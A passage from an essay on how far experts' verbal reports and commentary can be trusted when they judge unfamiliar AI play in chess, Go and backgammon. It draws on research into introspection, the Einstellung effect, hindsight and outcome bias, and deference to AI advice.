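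That is a good standard, but the experiment gives it only weak support. Each correlation was calculated from five pairs of averages, one for each fact. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.14 runs from −0.85 to 0.91, so the participants' reports may have been much more or less accurate than they appear. A later reanalysis of the data also found evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons.

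### Where the two sides agree

Ericsson and Simon replied that in many of these experiments, researchers had asked people for information that was never in their memory. The effect of the stockings' position appears only when a researcher compares the choices of many people. Without any such effect, about a quarter of the shoppers would still have chosen the pair on the right. A shopper who chose that pair can't remember that they would have chosen differently had the order changed, because they never made that comparison when choosing. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the experiment, also argues that sceptical readings of it are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal.

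Other questions encouraged people to guess. In an experiment with electric shocks, the researchers told participants that they had taken more shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" A theory is a natural answer to such a question. In many of the experiments, the questions also came too late for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory.

The two sides also disagree about a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most soon tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they had found the solution. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who remembered more than one step did mention the hint. Those who didn't mention it said the solution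 had come to them all at once, so the hint may have passed through short-term memory too briefly for them to remember it.

This explains why people forgot the hint, but not why some of them credited something else. Before giving the useful hint, Maier showed some participants a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found didn't help anyone solve the problem. All the participants who solved the problem after seeing both hints credited the useless one. Ericsson and Simon's theory allows for this, since they accept that people fill gaps in memory by inference. But a researcher who hears only the final explanation can't tell which parts were remembered and which were inferred.

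Defenders and critics of verbal reports agree that people usually know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached. The evidence for trusting verbal reports mostly concerns information of this kind, collected during the task or immediately afterwards, while the evidence against them mostly concerns people's explanations of what caused a choice.

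In a study by Schut and colleagues, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance and wrote that Black could use a rook to keep an extra pawn. This comment is good evidence that the player thought about the rook, but weaker evidence that the rook was why the player rejected the advance, which may have looked wrong before the player had calculated anything.

That player's report was also written, and writing can be more selective than speech. Ericsson and Simon cite a study by Silveira in which people's answers on a creativity test differed markedly in number and character when they wrote them down instead of saying them. Writing led people to evaluate and censor their ideas. A grandmaster who briefly considers a strange move may mention it aloud but leave it out of written notes.

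Reports that summarise many occasions are less reliable still. People who are asked afterwards how they solved a long series of problems may remember a few and generalise, or describe how one ought to solve such problems. Kramnik had 300 games to read before he named king safety as the main difference between two checkpoints. If someone had asked him afterwards which games had convinced him, his answer would have been much harder to trust than notes made while reading each game.

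### How much does speaking change performance?

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) tested both reactivity and veridicality in *The validity of verbal protocols*. Their 24 students each did four tasks: adding three three-digit numbers, solving anagrams, choosing between gambles, and completing the visual patterns of Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test. Each student did one task silently, one while thinking aloud, and two silently but reporting their thoughts after each problem. The table compares the average times for correct answers when students thought aloud and when they worked silently.

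| Task | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Time when silent | Time when thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | −14 percentage points | 14.8 seconds | 15.9 seconds |
| Anagrams | No significant change | 14.2 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Gambles | +20 percentage points | 33.8 seconds | 41.2 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | No significant change | 35.8 seconds | 38.4 seconds |

In the gambles task, students had to pick the gamble with the higher expected payoff. For example, they might choose between a 32 per cent chance of $6.90, worth $2.21 on average, and a 54 per cent chance of $4.30, worth $2.32. Russo and colleagues suggest that students with an experimenter listening may have done the multiplication properly instead of taking shortcuts. In the addition task, speaking may have made it harder to remember partial results.

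Ericsson and Simon's theory allowed for speaking to cause trouble with addition, which puts a heavy load on short-term memory. It predicted no change in accuracy for the gambles and some risk of change for Raven's matrices, where people have to put pictures into words. But accuracy changed for the gambles and not for Raven's matrices. Russo and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on theory to predict when speaking is harmless, and should compare people who speak with a silent control group on each task.

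The exact size of the changes is uncertain, because only six students did each task in each condition. Different students judged the gambles aloud and silently, and the six who judged them aloud may already have been better at judging gambles.

Reports made afterwards differed from think-aloud protocols in all four tasks. Students who had only their answers to remind them reported 25 per cent fewer thoughts for addition and 74 per cent fewer for Raven's matrices than those who spoke while working. Russo and colleagues took this as evidence of forgetting. Students who saw the addition problem again reported 13.3 thoughts per problem, compared with 10.1 from those who spoke while adding. (The article's text calls this a 32 per cent decrease, but its table shows an increase of 32 per cent.)

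The students who spoke while adding may have had some of these extra thoughts without mentioning them. But anyone looking at an addition problem can work out the steps they must have taken, even if they don't remember them. A commentator who explains a finished game with the board in view can do the same. The comparisons are also small, since only three students did each task with each kind of reminder.

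A much larger body of evidence comes from *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011), which combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between plain thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than people who worked in silence. All the methods tended to make people slower.

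One experiment that Ericsson and Simon reviewed shows how explaining can help. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. During training with two to five disks, some participants had to give a reason for every move. They found more efficient solutions than the others, and later solved a six-disk puzzle faster and in fewer moves. Gagné and Smith believed that having to give reasons had forced these participants to think.

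Although thinking aloud has an average effect close to zero, it could still help with some tasks and hinder others, as Russo and colleagues found. *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task* (Ali and Peebles, 2013) reports a more recent case, in which 60 students interpreted six line graphs. Students who studied each graph silently before describing it gave more correct interpretations than those who thought aloud. Neither the experimenter's presence nor the chance to give a summary at the end seemed to explain the difference. But the researchers marked the students' spoken interpretations, so the silent students could organise their thoughts before saying anything that would be marked.

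These results suggest that research on AI play should ask for different kinds of report depending on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know how a grandmaster normally reacts to an engine's move should ask the player only to think aloud, because asking for reasons may make the player more careful than usual. That extra care is useful if the researcher wants the best possible verdict, so asking for reasons may help in that case. However, solving puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi is very different from judging a stronger player's moves, so the benefit may not carry over.

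### Steps that experts leave out

Practice makes some steps impossible to report. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run about ten times faster but hides its intermediate results. Beginners at chess may check each of their pieces to see whether it is under attack, and can describe doing so. A grandmaster just sees that a rook is under attack. The beginner may therefore explain more fully how to spot the danger, even though the grandmaster is much better at it.

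Making experts explain their steps can change their judgment. Ericsson and Simon describe an unpublished study by Baranowski in which psychologists made two series of clinical judgments. In the second series, some of them had to talk through their judgments and answer questions. This group took two or three times as long as the others and apparently began to weigh the information differently. A statistical model of how they had weighed it in one series predicted their judgments in the other less accurately than it did for the psychologists who didn't have to explain themselves.

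Surgical trainees need to know about decisions that experienced surgeons may no longer notice making. Educators use cognitive task analysis to find these missing steps. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* describes this group of methods as a way to capture decisions that nobody can observe directly. In the version set out in the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, interviewers go through an operation step by step with a group of experts, typically more than 15, prompting them for missing information and asking about errors they have made or seen. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* also lists think-aloud protocols and critical-incident interviews among the methods researchers use.

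A missing step in surgical instructions may become obvious when a trainee tries to follow them. Gaps in a chess grandmaster's explanation of a judgment are harder to find, because readers can accept the judgment without trying to reach it themselves.

The best-known think-aloud protocols in chess come from a study the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published in 1946. He showed world-class and expert players positions from games they didn't know and asked them to say what they were thinking as they chose a move. Later research found that success at this task is closely related to tournament performance, so the task tests something important to chess skill. His protocols recorded which moves the players considered, what replies they expected and how they evaluated the results.

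The protocols only partly explained why the grandmasters were better. The grandmasters chose better moves than the experts, but they didn't look much further ahead or consider many more moves. Their advantage seemed to lie largely in recognising what mattered in a position, so that good moves came to mind early. Ericsson and Simon note that de Groot's grandmasters often didn't mention the information that had led them straight to a move. For example, a protocol can show that a grandmaster thought of a bishop move first without showing what on the board suggested it.

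Some expert thinking is deliberate. In their 1998 article, Ericsson and Simon stress that experts who think aloud report planning, evaluation and reasoning, and that these contribute to their superior performance. In chess, a player can usually report calculating a line but may not know why it seemed worth calculating. This matters especially when experts judge an unfamiliar style of play, because the move they fail to consider may be the one the engine chose.

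### An accurate report of a mistaken judgment

Psychologists developed these methods to study the speaker's own thinking. An accurate protocol shows how an expert reached a judgment about a machine, but not whether the judgment is right. The grandmaster who moved the bishop to e3 instead of g5 could have said, "Bishop e3, develops, covers d4, good." That could have been an accurate report of the player's thoughts even if g5 was the better move. A player may also recognise the best move at once and then explain it poorly.

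The evidence that thinking aloud is harmless has the same limit. If thinking aloud leaves performance unchanged, grandmasters who do it will judge an engine's moves about as well as they would in silence, and will still misjudge the moves they would have misjudged anyway.

These methods are even less able to confirm experts' attributions to an AI. An expert who says "I was worried about my king" may be reporting a thought that was in short-term memory, but "AlphaZero was worried about its king" can't be such a report, because the network's computation was never in the expert's memory. The expert has to work out what would plausibly influence the network, as the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study had to do for another person. Those outsiders often gave much the same answers as the participants, even when both were wrong. Chess experts may likewise agree on why an engine made a move without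 having any special knowledge of the engine.

A protocol is still useful for checking a verdict, because it contains specific claims, while an unexplained "bad move" gives a researcher much less to check. If a player rejects a capture because "then the rook hangs", the researcher can play the capture on the board and see whether Black wins the rook. If the rook is safe, the verdict was based on a mistake, even if the capture is bad for some other reason.

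What a player doesn't mention is harder to interpret. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's warning that a protocol is reliable "only for what it positively contains". If a grandmaster never mentions AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, they may have missed it or dismissed it too quickly to say so. The researcher can find out by showing them the position before the sacrifice and asking them to judge the move.

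## What distorts commentary on unfamiliar play?

Commentators explain play to an audience, live or in written notes, and the audience expects them to make sense of every important move. They therefore have less freedom to leave a sentence unfinished or admit confusion than a grandmaster who thinks aloud for a researcher. They also often know things that could sway their judgment, such as who won, whether a machine made the move and how an engine scores it.

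### What commentators talk about

Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017), in *How the Experts Do It*, studied professional commentators on StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. They randomly chose one game from each of ten matches at leading tournaments in 2016 and 2017. Two commentators covered each game, with 16 commentators in all. The players were human, but the researchers hoped to learn how software should explain an AI's behaviour.

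They set aside jokes and other irrelevant remarks, which left 1,024 explanations. They then sorted these by the question each one implicitly answered, using a list from earlier research on what people ask about computer systems, to which they added a category for judgments of quality. One explanation could answer several questions. Two researchers independently coded about a third of the explanations, with 80 per cent agreement, then divided up the rest.

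| Implicit question | Explanations | Share of all 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the player do, or what is happening? | 595 | 58% |
| What could happen? | 376 | 37% |
| How should one play here? | 233 | 23% |
| How good was that action? | 112 | 11% |
| Why did the player do it? | 27 | 3% |
| Why didn't the player do something else? | 6 | 1% |

Only about one explanation in nine contained a verdict, and about one in thirty gave a reason for a player's choice. The scarcity of reasons surprised Dodge and colleagues, because in an earlier study 19 per cent of people had wanted to know why a system acted as it did. They suggest that a knowledgeable audience may not have needed reasons, or that the commentators had no time to connect events to earlier ones.

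The commentators made more attributions than these figures suggest. One of them praised a manoeuvre and added that the player "knows he can't fight Neeb front on right now". Dodge and colleagues cite this as a judgment of quality, but the commentator was also claiming to know what the player knew. That is a reasonable guess about a human professional, but the commentator would have had much less reason to say it about an AI. Listeners might still have accepted it as part of the compliment.

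The commentators focused on battles. They nearly always kept open a display of what each player was building, and usually switched away from it when something was about to happen. They opened the list of each side's units 51 times, 30 of them when a battle was imminent. They looked up past losses and similar statistics only 13 times, 10 of them just after a battle. When two fights broke out at once, one pair watched one and only later noticed that a player had lost a base in the other. Researchers who use commentary to study an AI will therefore find plenty about its battles but little about the decisions it makes outside them, which may be where it differs most from human players.

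Commentary is distorted partly because commentators have to entertain as well as explain. They fill dull stretches with jokes, and they hear each other's opinions before giving their own. A researcher would rather have separate opinions on a fixed set of decisions, including dull ones, from experts who are free to say they don't know. Commentary is also closer to the explaining Ericsson and Simon warned about than to thinking aloud, so having to be clear may change how commentators think about a move. Commentators who write notes have more time, but they usually already know how the game ended.

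### Familiar ideas can hide better ones

The first good idea that comes to mind can stop a person from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, measured it with a chess position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a trick that every strong player knows, in which White sacrifices the queen so that one of Black's own pieces blocks the king's escape. This took five moves, while the other, less familiar way took only three.

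The researchers asked 34 strong players to find the shortest win and gave them unlimited time. All six grandmasters found the three-move mate, as did three of the six international masters and two of the 11 masters. None of the 11 candidate masters, the weakest group, found it. The researchers then moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone who had failed now found the shorter mate, so they had been capable of finding it the first time.

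To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the second version to weaker players. Among those rated about 600 points below the masters, 13 per cent solved it. When the familiar mate was also available, 18 per cent of the masters had found the same solution. By the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent should score only about 3 per cent against them. On this problem, the familiar idea reduced the masters' success rate to about that of players 600 points weaker.

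The players didn't notice that the first solution they saw was holding their attention. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a further experiment, which recorded the eye movements of new candidate masters. These players quickly saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. But their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and none of them found the alternative. They were presumably sincere, and people can usually report what they are attending to, but these players were wrong. A commentator who says "I've looked for something better and there isn't anything" may be making the same mistake.

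The effect seems to depend on the familiar move being good enough. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices. In a problem where the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it. In three problems where the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it. When grandmasters disagree with AlphaZero, the familiar move is usually good but not the best. The bishop move to e3, for example, was good enough that nothing prompted the grandmaster to look further.

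The best players resist the effect better than others, but it is hard to say how much better. All six grandmasters in the first experiment succeeded, but with so few players the true success rate could be as low as 54 per cent, and the curve that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to their data gives 64 per cent for a typical grandmaster. In a second experiment, with four more ordinary tactical problems, grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for candidate masters.

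A third experiment, on strategy, is closer to what makes AlphaZero's play unfamiliar. Twelve specialists in one opening first solved a position where a standard plan worked, then one where a bishop's placement made the same plan bad. In the final position the bishop was on the same square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most of the players had mentioned the right plan and rejected it.

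Bilalić and colleagues attribute the grandmasters' success to their greater knowledge. That knowledge may help them less with AlphaZero, because the better move in these experiments always relied on an idea that strong players already knew. However, the players had to find the better move themselves, while a commentator sees it on the board. The greater danger then is that the commentator will rely too much on a familiar idea to explain the move. A commentator who has recognised an attack on the king may go on explaining quiet moves as preparation for it, though these experiments didn't test explanations.

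### Knowing how it ended

Someone who annotates a finished game usually knows the result. Hindsight bias can then make the result seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias can make a decision seem better because it turned out well, even if the annotator knows exactly how risky it was.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 article) reports the classic experiment on hindsight. Students read a short account of an event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some also read a final sentence giving one of the four as the actual result, whether or not it was true. Students gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning without that sentence, and 57 per cent when it said the British had won. Reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons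 of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The supposed result also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students rated this at 5.8 if they believed that the British had won and 4.1 if they believed that the Gurkhas had. The same thing could easily happen in chess notes. An annotator might point to the weak pawn on h6 if a queen sacrifice wins and to the missing queen if it fails, though the pawn is weak and the queen is gone in either case. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, they couldn't fully do it.

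FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021), who ran the successful one, tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The two failures, from 2024 and 2025, have similar designs and may use the same sample of 431 Brazilians, in which case they count as one. Hartmut Blank and colleagues (2026), in a passage that Rubin quotes, write that psychologists have probably overestimated how general hindsight bias is. They concluded this after finding no evidence that scientists who register their predictions in advance are protected against it.

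Some of what looks like bias may also be learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes work by Groß and colleagues (2023), who found that people misremembered their earlier estimates even when they had learned only the true values of other, similar items. They also became better at estimating new ones. An annotator who sees an attack succeed may similarly learn something true about such attacks, and then forget having doubted that this one would work.

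The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 per cent of patients. The students knew these figures, so the result gave them no further information about the decision. Yet they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the cases, they rated successes 0.70 points higher than matching failures.

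Each student had rated both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which would have reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the two versions differed by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the physician or the patient made the decision. Among people who said outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64, so asking annotators to promise to ignore the result does little to prevent this bias.

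Some of the best evidence that professionals show the bias too comes from football. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared shots that went in off the post with shots from similar places that hit the post and stayed out. The study covered more than 13,000 shots, according to The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*. The players who scored hadn't performed better on average, but journalists and fans rated them higher, and managers gave them more playing time in the next match (University of Technology Sydney, 2019). Journalists could argue that ratings should reward goals, but the managers' decisions are harder to defend because they were choosing a team for a different match.

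Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?*, found that coaches of professional footballers sharply lowered their ratings of players after narrow defeats. The bias was worse when a coach's evaluation drew on less complete measures of performance. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a similar result for experienced pilots judging flight decisions. Both groups were judging their own specialty, so there is little reason to expect grandmasters to avoid the bias. If Ferguson's finding applies to them, their claims about what a network understands should be more biased than their verdicts on its play, because there is no good measure of that understanding.

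Chess players call the habit of praising the winner's moves "annotating by result". It is a particular problem with AlphaZero, which hardly ever lost. The program won every decisive game of its match against Stockfish, so nobody could have annotated a game it lost because a sacrifice failed. Kramnik's view that 16k misjudged exchanges has a similar weakness, because 16k lost all the games he read, so he never saw the same exchanges lead to a win.

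Judging moves by the game's result is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a good outcome is evidence of a good decision when the decision-maker may have known things that the judge doesn't. This applies to an engine that has examined far more lines than the annotator. But a win is weak evidence that any one of the 40 or so moves leading to it was good. A player can win despite a bad sacrifice, and an annotator who reasons from the result will praise it along with the good moves.

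### Lower marks for new ideas

Experts may also mark down an idea just because it is new. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues tested this in 2016 by randomly assigning reviewers to medical research proposals, which produced 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairings. They measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its keywords that had never appeared together in earlier research. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the problems.

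The random assignment rules out the possibility that harsh reviewers happened to get the novel proposals. It doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, because novel projects may fail more often and nobody knew which of these proposals would have succeeded. Chess offers a better test. A researcher could pair moves that a strong engine scores equally, one common in human games and the other very rare, and ask masters to rate both without saying who played them. If the rare moves got lower ratings, novelty itself would be the likely reason.

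A commentator with this bias would call a strange but good move a mistake, or a lucky one. The bias probably matters less for AlphaZero today than for an unknown program. Commentators know how strong AlphaZero is and see what a move leads to, while the reviewers were judging research that hadn't happened yet. Players may even value novelty more when it comes from a famous engine. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines praised its new ideas, although some then played something more familiar.

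Experts' ideas of good play can also differ from what wins. Dodge and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 20 experienced StarCraft players assessed the skill of competing programs. The players' ranking differed from one based on win rates because they gave more weight to qualities such as decision-making. This may have been reasonable, since a program that beats other programs can be less effective against people. But such judges will tend to underrate an AI that wins in a way that doesn't look like good decision-making.

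### Who made the move

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors judge the same advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who had less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the doctors believed that an AI had. The doctors rated the quality of the advice and then made their own diagnosis.

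The radiologists gave lower ratings to advice with the AI label. The difference was about half a point, roughly half as large as the difference between right and wrong advice. The other doctors showed no significant difference. Yet the label had no significant effect on how accurately either group diagnosed the X-rays. The radiologists apparently criticised the AI's advice more but relied on it about as much. (An effect on diagnosis may have been too small for the study to detect. For radiologists, the data are compatible with the human label more than doubling the odds of a correct diagnosis.)

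Expert ratings of AI are worrying because researchers usually record what experts say rather than what they would do. If a grandmaster calls a move "mechanical" but would play it in a tournament, researchers who record only the comment will misjudge how good the grandmaster thinks the move is.

In the same experiment, some doctors also trusted the advice too much. Of the radiologists, 28 per cent gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, as did 42 per cent of the other doctors. About as many radiologists rejected all the wrong advice as followed it every time. Each doctor received only two wrong pieces of advice, so some may have ended up in either group by chance.

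*Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, describes people trusting AI advice both too much and too little. In one study of mammograms, even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when shown a wrong category that they believed an AI had suggested. Other research has found that people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

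These experiments tested working professionals on their own kind of task, so the results should carry over to chess better than most laboratory findings. But Gaube and colleagues' sample leaned towards less experienced doctors, and an online study carries no risk to patients. The machine's reputation is a bigger difference. A radiologist in 2021 could reasonably doubt that an AI read X-rays better than a colleague did, whereas no grandmaster doubts that a leading engine plays better chess than people do, so chess commentators today are more likely to defer too much. A commentator who would have called a move pointless in a club game may look for a deep idea behind it on learning that an engine played it. Deferring is sensible when judging whether the move is good, since the engine is usually right, but it also encourages the commentator to invent an idea when there isn't one.

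Labels can affect judgments of people as well. *Skin tone penalties* (2026), a working paper on football, compares shots that narrowly went in with shots that narrowly missed, much as Gauriot and Page did. It finds that scoring raised the match ratings of light-skinned players more than those of darker-skinned players who had done the same thing. The credit for a lucky success therefore depended on who the player was. Similarly, an engine with a great reputation may get more credit for a win than an unknown program would for the same moves.

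### Seeing one's own style in the machine

Garry Kasparov, world chess champion from 1985 to 2000, wrote about AlphaZero in a December 2018 editorial for *Science*, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*. He admitted to being pleased that AlphaZero had "a dynamic, open style like my own" (Kasparov, 2018). Conventional wisdom had led him to expect that machines would approach perfection through endless dry manoeuvring and draws. DeepMind (2018) put a similar remark of his on its page announcing the full results.

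Kasparov compared AlphaZero's style to his own because it preferred active pieces to extra material and chose positions that looked risky to him. A researcher could check this by counting how often AlphaZero gives up material without winning it back soon, and comparing the rate with those in games by Kasparov and by quieter champions. They could also give AlphaZero positions from Kasparov's games and see how often it picks his move, then do the same for other players. Without such comparisons, "like my own" may mean only that Kasparov noticed and remembered the games that resembled his, and a champion known for patient defence might have picked out different ones.

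Kasparov also suggested why AlphaZero plays this way. He argued that other programs reflect the priorities of their programmers, but AlphaZero programs itself, so "its style reflects the truth". Taken with his first remark, this implies that the truth about chess looks a lot like his own chess, a conclusion that flatters him. AlphaZero's training doesn't establish that its style reflects the truth. Learning without human examples removes one source of prejudice, but the network's design and random starting point can still affect its preferences, as the copies of AlphaZero with opposite opening preferences showed.

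His observation about active pieces may still be accurate. McGrath and colleagues found that mobility gained weight in AlphaZero's evaluations during training, which is consistent with what he saw. The experiments on hindsight and fixation don't test whether people see themselves in a machine, so one former champion's comments can illustrate this tendency but not show how common it is. To find out, researchers could give the same games to masters with very different styles and ask each of them which human player the engine resembles. If most of them named a player like themselves, their answers would reflect their own styles more than the engine's.

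### When an engine's evaluation is on screen

Many chess broadcasts now show an engine's evaluation next to the board, often as a bar that moves when either side gains an advantage. This makes commentators' verdicts more accurate, because the engine is stronger than they are, but the verdicts are no longer independent evidence. If two commentators call a move a blunder just after the bar has dropped, they may agree only because they both saw the bar.

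Knowing the answer also makes a problem look easier than it is. Bilalić and colleagues showed both checkmates from their first experiment to 12 other experts (average rating 2231) and asked how many players would find the shorter one.

| Players | Predicted to find the shorter mate | Actually found it |
|---|---|---|
| International masters | 86% | 50% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% |
| Candidate masters | 59% | 0% |

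One of the 12 players told the researchers that they would need a harder problem, because no master would miss this one. The players did somewhat better with the tactical problems in the second experiment, but still predicted a 73 per cent success rate for candidate masters when the true figure was 35. This is the closest of these experiments to commentary with an engine, since strong players were judging chess with the solution in front of them. They weren't top grandmasters, who may be better at guessing what others will miss, or worse because so much is obvious to them.

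A commentator who can see an engine's best line is likely to make the same error. A human player who misses the line will seem careless, and an AI that finds it will seem to have done nothing special. A researcher who used such commentary to identify AI moves beyond human understanding would therefore miss some.

The engine's evaluation comes without reasons, so commentators have to supply their own. When the evaluation bar jumps after a quiet rook move, they have a few seconds to say why. They will look for something good about the move, much as Fischhoff's students found different facts important depending on who they thought had won. If the bar had fallen, the same commentators could have pointed to the square the rook had just left undefended. In both cases, the engine's score supports their verdict on the move but not their reason for it.

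StarCraft commentators have a similar problem, because they can see the whole map while each player sees only part of it. They deal with it by switching the display to one player's view. Dodge and colleagues counted 36 such switches, 29 of them to judge what a player had learned by scouting. Chess commentators can similarly hide the engine, though they can't forget an evaluation they have already seen.

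The point at which experts see an engine's evaluation may therefore matter more than whether they see it at all. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), several radiologists said that they study the X-ray and form a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI's output, then go back to check any differences. The doctors in Gaube and colleagues' study got the advice along with the X-ray, and often accepted it when it was wrong. A live commentator with an evaluation bar is in much the same position, and may never find out what they would have said about a move without it.

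## When have experts misjudged an engine's moves?

Some experts have taken an engine's sound move for a mistake, and others have found a deep idea in a move that was faulty or ordinary. The best-known cases come from Go, backgammon, poker and chess. Popular accounts often leave out what the expert said, what they knew at the time, and how quickly they changed their mind.

### Sound moves that looked like mistakes

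In March 2016 AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. This kind of move, called a shoulder hit, presses the opponent towards the edge. Players normally made it closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it seemed to give the opponent too much territory.

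Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, was explaining the game live in English. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking someone had relayed the move wrongly. Later in the broadcast he called it "a creative move" and said he didn't think he had seen it in a top player's game. After AlphaGo won, he praised the "great beauty" of its opening, according to the match log in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Redmond had no stronger engine to consult, so he revised his first opinion within hours by watching the game and thinking about it.

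Fan Hui, the European champion, was also watching. He had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, and had since helped DeepMind test it. He described the move to *Wired* magazine as "not a human move" and called it beautiful, but he did not say in either remark that it was the best one available.

David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, later looked up the program's figures and found a probability of one in 10,000 for the move. People sometimes repeat this number as though AlphaGo had taken a huge gamble. In fact it was the program's estimate that a human would play the move, as even the popular account by Neuron Makers explains, and it had nothing to do with the chance of winning. AlphaGo had learned to predict human moves from records of human games, and it used those predictions to decide which moves to examine first. In simplified form,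 its search kept examining the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

where *Q* is the average result found so far for the move (from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), *P* is the probability that a human would play it, *N* is the number of simulations so far, *n* is the number that began with this move, and *c* is a constant. With *c* at 1 and *P* at 0.0001, an untried move gets a bonus of only 0.01 after 10,000 simulations, but 0.1 after a million. A low *P* therefore delays the first look at a move. After that, the results count for more and more.

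In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017), a blog post about this mechanism, Bailey reasons that the move must have had a very high *Q* to overcome such a low *P*, and that AlphaGo must have learned the move's value from self-play. She adds that a second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have explored such moves, and so might not have played it.

Current engines rate move 37 as good but not extraordinary. In KataGo, a leading open-source Go engine, the estimate of who is winning hardly changes during this move and the next two or three. KataGo rates other moves about equally highly, and it also rates Lee's reply as good. Before any search, its network gives move 37 a probability of about 25 per cent. This doesn't contradict AlphaGo's one in 10,000, because KataGo's network learned mainly from its own games and predicts what a strong engine would play.

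People have misjudged move 37 twice. At first it looked like a mistake, and later people came to believe it had decided the game. Neuron Makers calls it the turning point, but KataGo's steady evaluation doesn't support that.

### How TD-Gammon changed backgammon openings

In backgammon, experts misjudged moves that had been standard practice for decades. Each player moves 15 checkers along a track of 24 points according to the dice. If a checker is alone on a point, an opponent who lands there sends it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent.

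The disagreement was about how to play a 1 in the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. "Slotting" moves a checker from the player's 6-point to the 5-point. The player hopes to cover it next turn and gain a valuable block, but risks being hit first. "Splitting" moves one of the two back checkers forward, which is safer but gains less.

Bill Robertie, a former world champion, recounts the history in *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (Robertie, 2006). For at least 150 years before the 1970s, players split with a 2-1. Then a new generation, many of them chess players, began slotting to build blocks quickly. They won so much that by the end of the 1970s a player could go through a whole tournament without seeing a split. Their results seemed to prove slotting was right, although they could have been winning for other reasons.

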